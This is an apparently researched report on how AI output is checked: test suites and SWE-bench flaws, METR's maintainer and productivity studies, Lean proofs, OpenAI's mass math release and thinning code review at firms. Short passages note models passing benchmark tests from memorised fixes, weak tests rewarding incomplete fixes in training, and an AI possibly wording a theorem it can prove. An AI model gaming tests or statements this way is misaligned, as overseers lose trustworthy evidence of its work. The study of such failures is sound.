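A user with many tasks can shift attempts from those that look impossible to the others. Bae (2026) tested this in *Give Up to Get More* by replaying stored attempts, mostly from small, older models. On the hardest set of mathematics problems, with an average of 16 attempts per problem, giving every unsolved problem an equal turn solved 14 percent. Using a related model's past results to choose which problems to retry raised this to about 27 percent. Without information about individual problems, no method did noticeably better than equal turns.

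Bae also simulated checking errors on four hard sets of problems, with average success rates between 1 and 9 percent. Rejecting 20 percent of right answers barely reduced the gain from choosing what to retry. Accepting 2 percent of wrong answers reduced it by about 40 percent, and accepting 5 percent almost eliminated it. At the 5 percent rate, there is a 56 percent chance that the check accepts a wrong answer to an impossible problem within 16 attempts, which ends the retries.

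## Software tests and formal proofs as checks

Software tests and proof checkers such as Lean are among the checks that need the least human effort, because a computer can run them thousands of times without anyone watching. But they check only what someone has written down, which may differ from what that person wanted.

### What a test suite checks

Suppose an online shop charges $5 for delivery on orders under $50 and nothing on orders over $50. A programmer writes two tests. One checks that the delivery function returns 5 for a $20 order, and the other checks that it returns 0 for an $80 order. A *test suite* is a collection of such tests, and a change to the code passes the suite only if it passes every test.

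A function can pass both of these tests and still be wrong. It could charge nothing from $30 upwards, or charge $5 on every order except one of exactly $80. Neither the tests nor the shop's rule specifies what to charge on an order of exactly $50.

More tests help, but rare mistakes are still hard to catch. If a mistake affects a share f of inputs and the suite tries n inputs at random, the chance that every test misses it is (1 − f)ⁿ. A hundred tests miss a mistake that affects one input in a hundred about 37 percent of the time. If the mistake affects one input in 10,000, they miss it 99 percent of the time, and a 95 percent chance of catching it would take about 30,000 tests. Programmers do better than random testing by choosing inputs where mistakes are likely, such as the $50 boundary, but then the suite depends on their guesses about what will go wrong. Tests like these also can't show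 whether a colleague could understand the code or whether it repeats something the project already has.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that SWE-bench, the benchmark of real problem reports behind several results above, uses two kinds of test. The first kind fails on the original code and passes once someone has fixed the problem. The second kind, regression tests, passes both before and after a correct fix, so a failure means the change has broken something else. The model sees the problem report and the code but not the tests, and its fix has to pass all of them. SWE-bench Verified contains the 500 problems left after experts reviewed 1,699 and removed those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions.

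### What maintainers thought of code that passed

A project's maintainers, who decide what goes into its shared code, may reject a change that passes its tests. In March 2026, METR published a study of how often this would happen. It recruited four maintainers from three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written pull requests, covering 95 problems and five models. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written a change, and METR asked them to judge it much as they would in real life.

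The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68 percent of them. Because review is noisy, METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model whose changes the maintainers would merge 34 percent of the time gets an adjusted score of 50 percent. Merge rates averaged about 24 percentage points below test scores after this adjustment, and about 35 points below without it.

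The two gaps imply that about 58 percent of the models' changes passed the tests and that the maintainers would have merged about 23 percent of all the models' changes. The maintainers would therefore have refused about six in ten of the AI changes that passed, compared with about three in ten of the human ones. If the maintainers' judgments were correct, the tests had a false acceptance rate of about 45 percent. Maintainers also reviewed 31 AI changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found that the tests had rejected a valid fix for only one problem.

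METR sorted the refusals by their main reason. Some changes didn't fix the problem or had bugs, and others broke unrelated code. The mildest refusals were about code quality, such as long-winded code or code that ignored the project's conventions. The reasons shifted as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more changes that passed without working properly. Claude Opus 4 was accepted only slightly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its failures were only about quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models.

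The merge rate counts all these refusals equally, although a clumsy variable name is much easier to fix than a bug that reaches users. Someone who needs to run a script only once might accept code that a maintainer would send back. For that user, the tests' false acceptance rate would be lower than 45 percent.

METR also expressed the gap in terms of each model's 50 percent time horizon.

| Model | Time horizon if tests decide | Time horizon if maintainers decide |
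|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The time horizon shrinks by more than the success rate does. When success falls only slowly as tasks get longer, a moderate drop in success at every length greatly shortens the task length at which half of attempts succeed. The individual figures are uncertain because SWE-bench gives only ranges for how long its problems take, such as 15 minutes to an hour, and METR had to extrapolate beyond them. METR is confident only that the tests overstate the time horizon by a large amount.

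The study doesn't show that the models couldn't write acceptable code. Each model had one chance to submit a fix, while a human developer would normally revise theirs after hearing the maintainer's objections, and METR thinks better instructions could have solved many of the quality problems. The maintainers also worked without the projects' usual automated checks. But METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI. The sample covered only three open-source projects, and the human fixes changed only about 17 lines on average.

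The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and maintainers may accept much more of the code that later models write. But the tests still measure only part of what maintainers look for, so a high score is weak evidence that the code is ready to merge.

### Faulty tests and remembered answers

Some tests are also wrong. OpenAI audited 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4 percent).

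The most common flaw, in 35.5 percent of the audited problems, was tests that required details the description didn't mention. For one problem, the tests look for a function named "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the description, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for additional features. One description covers a single bug in a root-finding function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three bugs, so models that fixed the one described still failed.

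The 82 flawed problems make up 16 percent of the full set, so a model relying only on the descriptions could score at most about 84 percent. The best score had already reached 80.9 percent, which left little room for legitimate improvement. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a new parameter, "edit_only", that the description didn't explicitly specify. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the Django web framework had added a parameter of that name in about version 4.1.

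The model had apparently learned this from public material during training. OpenAI also probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and each could reproduce details of some problems or their fixes. Given only a problem's identification number, Gemini reproduced details of both the description and the fix. A memorized fix may work, but it is poor evidence of how the model would do on a problem that nobody has solved.

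OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. It later audited SWE-Bench Pro too, and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. AI agents and researchers marked 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, and software engineers marked 249 in a separate review. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken.

The pass rate of frontier models on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If only 70 percent of the tasks are sound, a model that passes 80.3 percent must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It could have passed some of these from memory or by lucky guesses, and others because weak tests accepted incomplete fixes. For 9.4 percent of all tasks, the engineers most often chose weak tests as the flaw, compared with 4.1 percent in the review by agents and researchers.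 Even people who look for weak tests may therefore miss many of them.

Weak tests matter beyond benchmarks because developers also use tests to train models. If an incomplete fix passes and earns the same reward as a complete one, training does not favour the complete fix. Hiding the tests, as SWE-bench does, prevents a model from writing code to fit them, but this fails once the answers are in the model's training data.

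### Proofs that cover every input

A proof can cover all the inputs that tests leave out. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026) describes an AI with no special training in theorem proving that converted zlib, a compression library, from C to Lean. The Lean version passed the test suite, and the AI then proved that the code was correct for every input.

Proving a program correct means proving that it meets a written specification. For a compression program, a natural requirement is that compressing a file and then decompressing it returns the original. A program that left every file unchanged would meet this requirement without compressing anything. A proof removes the uncertainty about untested inputs, but someone still has to decide what the specification should require.

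*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a person or an AI writes a precise statement and a proof of it. A small program called the kernel then checks each step against a fixed set of rules and rejects the proof if any step fails. The kernel checks only the finished proof, so it doesn't matter whether the author found it by insight or by thousands of random guesses.

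If Lean's kernel has no bugs, an accepted proof guarantees that the statement follows from Lean's basic assumptions. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) acknowledges that the kernel has had a bug that allowed false acceptances and could have more. Checking an exported proof with independent software guards against this. False rejections are far more common, because Lean rejects a proof that has the right idea but is missing one step. However, an AI can read the error message and try again.

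Until recently, most of the work was in writing the proof in a form that Lean could check. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and was about 500,000 lines long. In 2026, Anthropic's AI wrote a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a frontier model can use to verify their own papers.

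Mathematicians constantly build on results that they haven't checked themselves, a problem that Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck". With Lean, a computer can do most of the checking, though a big proof may need a powerful one. When Anthropic asked the Xena post's author to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's own machine ran out of memory. The code compiled only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

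### Is it the right theorem?

Lean checks a proof of the statement the author typed, which may differ from the one the author meant. Xena gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the example is false. Lean still accepts it as a meaningful statement.

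This mistake does little harm, since nobody could prove the false version. A statement that is true but too easy is more dangerous. If the code covered only the case n = 4, which Fermat proved himself, Lean would correctly accept a proof. A reader who saw only the title and the words "checked in Lean" might believe the code proved the whole theorem.

Someone who knows both Lean and the subject therefore has to read the statement and the definitions it relies on. How long this takes varies greatly. OpenAI's model proved a major result about the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, in a 199-page paper. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the formal statement takes nine lines and uses a definition of the function from Mathlib, Lean's main library. Human experts check that library carefully, so anyone who trusts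 it needs to read only the nine lines.

When Mathlib lacks the definitions a formal statement needs, a person checking the statement has much more to read. One proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code outside Mathlib. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions in an AI-generated library. The Xena post reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of those definitions carefully.

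Xena argues that the best evidence for Axiom's statement is that its system proved it. A mistake in a definition would often make the theorem false, and then no proof would exist. This evidence is weaker if the AI also chose the wording, because it might end up with a version that it can prove. This risk arises in practice because Axiom's tool translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean and then looks for a proof, as Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes.

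A faulty definition in a shared library could also introduce errors into every theorem that uses it. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are sympathetic to putting all of mathematics into formal code but oppose doing it as quickly as possible. They think a badly run effort would probably do lasting damage.

### Four thousand problems

Mathematics offers the clearest case of an AI producing valuable work despite a low success rate. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). It therefore solved or made progress on about 9 percent of them. By Leech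 and colleagues' count, OpenAI claims full solutions to 63 percent of the 372 problems, or about 6 percent of those tried.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues put the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If each failed attempt cost the same, the retry formula gives $1,100 to $11,000 for each problem with a solution or progress, before the cost of checking. The most prominent results may have cost much more, since the zeta function result didn't come from the standard procedure.

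No one could have bought these answers from mathematicians at that price. Lech's multiplicity conjecture, one of the problems the model's papers address, had been open since 1960. When people can't do a task at any realistic cost, the break-even success rate is close to zero, so an AI that fails more than 90 percent of the time is still worth running if someone can pick out its successes. The failures also did no harm, because OpenAI could leave them unpublished.

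Picking out the successes was easier for some papers than for others. About 45 percent came with Lean code, according to Xena, and Leech and colleagues counted 42 percent with a complete formal proof. Of the 290 theorems with code Xena discusses, around 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. For the paper on Lech's conjecture, for example, the code proves Corollary 5.4, which is an impressive result but not the full conjecture. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the code covered the main theorems in these cases, but someone who counted every paper with Lean code as proved would have been wrong about 13 percent of the time.

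OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper, and the other two relied on a construction from that paper. None of the three came with Lean code. A complete formal proof of the first paper's main theorem would have exposed the mistake, because Lean's kernel would have rejected the faulty step. Leech and colleagues count 14 other papers that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level.

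The withdrawals also show how errors can spread through a large release when its papers depend on each other. Hilbert's tenth problem for rational numbers is whether any algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions. The model's paper on this problem relies on two other new results from the same release. Until someone checks those two results, even a careful reader of the Hilbert paper can't be sure its conclusion holds.

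Roughly 400 of the 722 papers came with no Lean code, so experts have to check them by reading. Most of that work falls to mathematicians outside OpenAI, and the cost of a few thousand dollars per result doesn't include it. In November, a Xena post pointed out that nobody had systematically run Xena's recommended checks on the papers with code, though the post's author had no reason to expect failures.

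The value of the results is mostly mathematical so far. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical use for any of them. He expects that some would follow if the relevant mathematicians came to understand the new ideas in the papers. A proof checker such as Lean can't supply that understanding, because it confirms that a theorem is true without explaining why.

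### An answer that others could rerun

Some answers are easy to check without a proof. Widely used American standards for elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much of the data sent over the internet, rely on "seed" numbers. The National Security Agency supplied these without explanation for a standard adopted in 2000, and some people suspected that it had chosen them to create a secret weakness. Human searchers followed an agency employee's recollection that the seeds came from a joke phrase.

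In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* that an internal Claude model had found the source of the NIST elliptic curve seeds in less than half an hour. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that started from the time on a computer's clock. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result, as he describes in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*.

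Anyone can check this answer by running the generator from the right starting point and comparing its output with the published seeds. Each seed is 160 bits long, so a wrong method would have about one chance in 10⁴⁸ of producing a particular seed by luck. The checker doesn't need to follow Claude's reasoning or know how many wrong guesses came first. The match establishes where the numbers came from, which makes it much less plausible that the agency built in a weakness, though it doesn't rule that out.

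### Are easily checked tasks the easiest to learn?

Jason Wei's 2025 essay on the asymmetry of verification also proposes a "verifier's law", which holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. He expects AI to solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. The reasoning is that training by trial and reward requires grading huge numbers of attempts. It works best when everyone agrees on what a good answer is and a computer can check many answers at once, within seconds and with few errors. It also helps if the check can rank answers by quality, since a model learns little if all its attempts fail equally.

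Progress since then fits the prediction well. Pass rates on SWE-Bench Pro more than tripled in eight months, although flawed tests make the true gain uncertain. AI has proved theorems that people had failed to prove for decades, and Redwood Research found that AI has a much longer time horizon on easily checked software tasks than on METR's standard set. But easily checked tasks are also the easiest to build benchmarks from, so researchers have better evidence of progress on them than on other tasks, even if the real difference in progress is small.

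AI has also improved quickly at work that no program can grade reliably, including the professional tasks in GDPval. Claude Sonnet 4.5's gains in METR's study came mostly from code quality, which the tests didn't measure. Developers may have found ways to reward good work of this kind, for example by using another AI as a grader. If so, "easy to verify" covers much more than tests and proofs.

Skills that a model learns on one kind of task may carry over to others. The AI that proved the zlib code correct had no special training in theorem proving, and OpenAI's model wrote hundreds of papers in ordinary mathematical prose as well as Lean code. But Marcus (2026) argues in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that OpenAI's model could be a step towards general intelligence, or could just exploit Lean and artificial training data in a field where answers are easy to verify. He could not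 tell which because OpenAI had disclosed too little about its methods.

METR's study allows a more direct check of Wei's law. Maintainers need time and expertise to review code, while a computer can run tests in seconds, so the law implies that test scores should rise faster than merge rates. In METR's data, adjusted merge rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR looked only at models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. Both estimates are in the direction Wei's law predicts, but they are too noisy to confirm that models have improved faster at passing tests than at writing code that maintainers would accept.

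## Whether programmers save time once checking is counted

Tests miss much of what maintainers look for, so programmers also have to read and correct AI-written code. In early 2025, METR timed experienced programmers with and without AI and found that AI made them slower. AI has improved greatly since then, and later studies mostly suggest that it now saves time, but how much is uncertain.

### Sixteen programmers in early 2025

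*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial by METR. The 16 programmers worked on open-source projects that averaged more than a million lines of code and that they had contributed to for an average of five years. They listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each. When they could use AI, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time.

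Tasks took 19 percent longer when the programmers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The programmers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, and after the study they still thought it had cut it by 20 percent. A programmer's feeling of having saved time is therefore poor evidence that AI saved any. Outside experts also predicted a cut, with economists expecting 39 percent and machine learning researchers 38 percent. Some participants said that working with AI took less effort, which may be why 69 percent kept using Cursor after the study.

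The measured time ran until the change was ready to merge. It included the programmer's own checking and any revisions after a colleague's review, but not the time the colleague spent reviewing, so the trial would not have counted any extra time colleagues needed to review AI code. Revisions after review took an average of 15 minutes with AI and 9 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

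To find out where the time went, the researchers labelled screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds. In 44 usable recordings of tasks that allowed AI, programmers spent about 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4 percent waiting for the AI. They also spent time writing prompts. Compared with when they worked without AI, they were idle for a somewhat larger share of the time and spent a smaller share writing code and looking for information.

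If those shares hold for all the tasks, a job that took 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, including about 11 minutes of checking and 5 of waiting. Checking in this narrow sense therefore accounts for more than half of the extra time. With instant checking and no other change, the job would have taken 108 minutes, which is still longer than without AI. The total time spent checking was probably higher, because the researchers labelled testing and debugging separately, and some of that time must have gone on finding out whether the AI's code worked.

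Failed attempts also took time. Programmers using Cursor accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. By the break-even formula, an AI that succeeds 44 percent of the time saves time only if trying it and checking the result take less than 44 percent of the time the work would take by hand. The real threshold was lower, because accepted code often needed more work. Three-quarters of the programmers said they read every line of AI code, and 56 percent said they often had to make major changes to it. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded everything and solved it by hand.

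These programmers were also unusually quick without help, which made it harder for AI to save them time. The slowdown was larger on the kinds of task they knew best. Much of what they knew about their projects was not written down. One explained that a line of code had to stay because of an odd case involving older data, information the model had no access to. Becker and colleagues point out that their results are compatible with large time savings on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. Even in this trial, AI didn't slow the programmers down on the tasks where they had predicted the biggest savings.

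### Why the follow-up probably understates the saving

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. It published the results in February 2026 in a post titled *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026). The trial covered more than 800 tasks by 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial.

| Programmers | Change in time per task when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
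|---|---|---|
| Original group, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning from the original group, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New recruits, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A negative number means tasks took less time with AI. In its post, METR calls the second result a "speedup of -18%", which is easy to misread as a slowdown. Both later intervals include zero, so the trial alone can't rule out that AI made no difference.

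METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because programmers who expected a lot from AI avoided working without it. Some refused to take part, and METR had probably made refusals more common by cutting the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Among those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One programmer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it, which kept savings of 90 percent out of the data.

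Some programmers also failed to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If the unfinished tasks were the long ones, the measured average time without AI is too short, which makes the saving from AI look too small. METR thinks the true saving was probably larger than its estimates, but the data give very little evidence of how much larger.

An independent reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), fits this explanation. It estimates that AI sped up the tasks in the trial by 6 percent overall, and by 12 percent where programmers had expected to save a lot of time. Leaving out more of the tasks with large expected savings would lower the average.

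The follow-up provides less information than the first trial about how long checking takes, because METR's post gives only the total time per task. AI might have saved time because it failed less often, its code was easier to check, or programmers did something else while it ran. Some participants found it hard to record their time because they worked on an unrelated task until the agent had finished. Programmers who work this way lose almost no time waiting, but they still have to check the result.

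### What METR has found since

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and managers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked about the value of their work, the median gain was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Gains in speed and value can differ because people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise do. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard might not matter much to the project.

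These answers may be too high, because the programmers in the first trial badly misjudged their own speed. METR's staff, who knew about that result, reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. METR also examined seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could find public work by only two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

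METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) described a pilot that avoids the problem of people holding back tasks by giving everyone the same job, which was to make a script for training a model run faster. METR randomly gave each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Since everyone had AI, the pilot shows the benefit of a better model but not of using AI at all. The work is also unusually easy to check, because anyone can run the script and time it.

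The same month, METR published an *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't use the assessment to work out how much time checking takes there.

### From lines of code to released software

Even if each task takes less time, the extra code may pile up before it reaches users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub as they adopted three kinds of AI tool. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. A supervised agent edits files while the developer watches, and an autonomous agent takes a whole task and returns a pull request.

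The researchers paired each adopter with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier who never adopted the tool. They used the earlier year because many apparent non-users in 2025 may have been using AI privately. They compared how each developer's output changed from the weeks before adoption. The table gives the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a release is a packaged version of the software.

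| Output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,630% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured | 30% |

The gains shrink from 180 percent in commits to 50 percent in projects and 30 percent in releases. Part of the last drop occurs because there is no releases figure for autonomous agents, which can't release software themselves. Without those agents, commits rise by about 145 percent and releases by 30 percent, which is still a large gap.

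The averages also give every developer equal weight, so going from one commit a week to two counts as a 100 percent gain. Among the most active quarter of developers, the three effects on commits add up to about 90 percent.

Since nobody assigned the tools at random, some developers may have adopted them as they were starting a busy period. To estimate how much this timing could affect the results, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on Docker, a popular programming tool that doesn't use AI. Developers who adopted Docker made 23 percent more commits in the long run. Even if that whole increase came from timing, a similar effect would explain only a small part of the 109 percent gain from supervised agents.

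The researchers also looked at whether people use the extra software. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Google's app store and the Chrome browser's extension store also added products faster than before. But total use of each month's new products in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, stayed roughly flat on the two phone stores and kept falling on Chrome. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 percent.

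Demirer and colleagues offer two explanations. The additional apps may be worse, because developers still have to test and polish an app and adapt it to what users want. Or the apps may be as good as before, but people have limited attention and take time to discover them. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. Only the first involves checking, and only in part, since an app can work perfectly without interesting users.

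### Is checking the bottleneck?

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by modeling software as a series of stages, each combining the previous stage's output with further effort, much of it human. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between that output and the further effort, which measures how easily more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. At an elasticity of zero, the two would be like bicycle frames and wheels, where extra frames are useless without extra wheels. The estimate is much closer to that case than to a high elasticity, which would let a team with plenty of code manage with much less human effort.

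Suppose one stage produces A times as much as before and people put the same effort into the next stage. With the paper's estimates, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

(0.75/A³ + 0.25)^(−1/3).

The 3 is (1 − 0.25)/0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. The 0.75 means that a 1 percent increase in one stage's output initially raises the next stage's by about 0.75 percent. Doubling the code raises the next stage's output by 43 percent, and no amount of extra code can raise it by more than 59 percent. Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228 percent. Applying the formula to that gain five times gives gains of 54, 30, 19, 13 and 9 percent for the next five stages. The measured gains were 51, 36, 11, 14 and 10 percent.

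The formula fits well, but the researchers chose two numbers to match only five results, all from autocomplete, and they call the exercise suggestive. Agents increased pull requests by more than the formula predicts, probably because they do some of the work at that stage themselves. The constraint may therefore loosen as AI takes over more of the later stages.

An elasticity of 0.25 also doesn't measure how much effort checking takes, because the human effort in the model includes coordination and design decisions as well as review. The model has a separate term for how much AI output a person can review, but the researchers don't estimate it. Their data are counts of commits and releases, not hours, and a release with three times as many improvements still counts as one release. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer says some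 of the bottlenecks are technical and mechanical tasks that people have to do because AI isn't good at them.

Chen and Stratton (2026) studied checking more directly in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, which covers 718 firms. They traced the shortfall after firms adopted AI agents to code review, which took longer and led to more comments and revisions.

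## Code review when AI writes most of the code

When AI lets every programmer submit more code, a firm can allow the review queue to grow, move people from writing code to reviewing it, or accept more changes with less reading. One software company that set out to double its output mostly accepted more changes with less reading. The hundreds of firms that Chen and Stratton studied seem to have relied more on longer queues and moving people to review.

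### A target of twice the output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer per month within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company set no limit on how much its developers could spend on AI.

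Output roughly doubled by the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as AI-written. Spending on Claude Code, the main tool, had reached $856 per developer per month, or about $19 per pull request, which would buy 15 minutes of an engineer's time at $75 an hour.

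AI's share of the increase is less clear. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, relative to coworkers' output in the same months. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started, and the gain reached about 46 percent at the level of use in April 2026. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once, and the data can't show whether AI caused it. Two other, more cautious methods put the average gain from adoption at only 14 and 18 percent, and neither estimate was statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

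The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the developers don't seem to have met the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

### Who read the code

The company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1 times. Since pull requests per developer grew 2.09 times, the number of active developers must have grown about 1.5 times. The number of people reviewing code also grew 1.5 times, so the average reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle, and the typical pull request was longer.

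As the volume of code grew, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent.

| What people did with the pull request | Before, per 100 pull requests | By April 2026, when the 100 had become 310 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
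| Approved it without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review it | 11 | 99 |

People commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, only slightly more than the growth in reviewers. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Almost all of the additional code was therefore approved without comment or received no human review. A reviewer who approves without comment may have read the code carefully and found no problems, or may not have read it at all, and reviewers under pressure have reasons to gradually stop reading.

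Close review also became slower. Before the surge, 90% of pull requests that received a human comment were finished within about 63 hours of the first commit. That figure peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. For all merged pull requests, the figure peaked near 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. He and colleagues attribute this drop to the company letting more changes skip human review, partly through a system of AI review and automatic approval that it introduced late in the period.

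The researchers also compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written ones took about 3 percent less time from the first saved change to opening the pull request. They took about 20 percent longer from the first human review to the merge and drew about 9 percent more human comments, but didn't go through more rounds of revision. Developers may have used AI for changes that were harder in ways the adjustment missed, so the AI may not have caused the whole delay.

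### What a flat revert rate misses

Reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, declined slightly as a share of all pull requests. They should have become more common if thinner review had let many more serious faults through. Developers also did not open bug fixes more often than new features in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures can't support a much stronger conclusion.

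A revert happens only if somebody notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides that undoing the change is better than repairing it. The revert rate therefore misses faults that nobody has found, faults that a developer fixed with new code, and code that works but will be hard to change next year. It also counts a revert for an outage that affects every customer the same as a revert for a misplaced button. And because the rate is a share of all changes, it can stay level while the number of failures grows. If the number of changes triples and the rate stays the same, the number of reverts triples too.

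Two other figures leave room for doubt. At the level of AI use in April 2026, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The extra fixes may have corrected old faults or repaired new AI-written code. Fixes may also have been easier to identify, because the researchers classified changes partly by their titles and AI writes more uniform titles. The share of pull requests that developers eventually merged also fell from 91 to 85 percent. The paper treats this as a slight drift, but the share left unmerged rose from 9 to 15 percent.

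### Slower review at hundreds of firms

A single company with an ambitious target and an unlimited AI budget may not be typical. Chen and Stratton studied firms that adopted AI tools at different times, comparing them before and after adoption. In the August 2026 version of their paper, AI agents raised the number of pull requests by 23 percent. They found no significant rise in resolved issues and could rule out a rise of more than 12 percent. Resolved issues are tasks a firm marks as finished once the code is in use. The issues hadn't become bigger either, judging by a model that predicted how long each would take an engineer.

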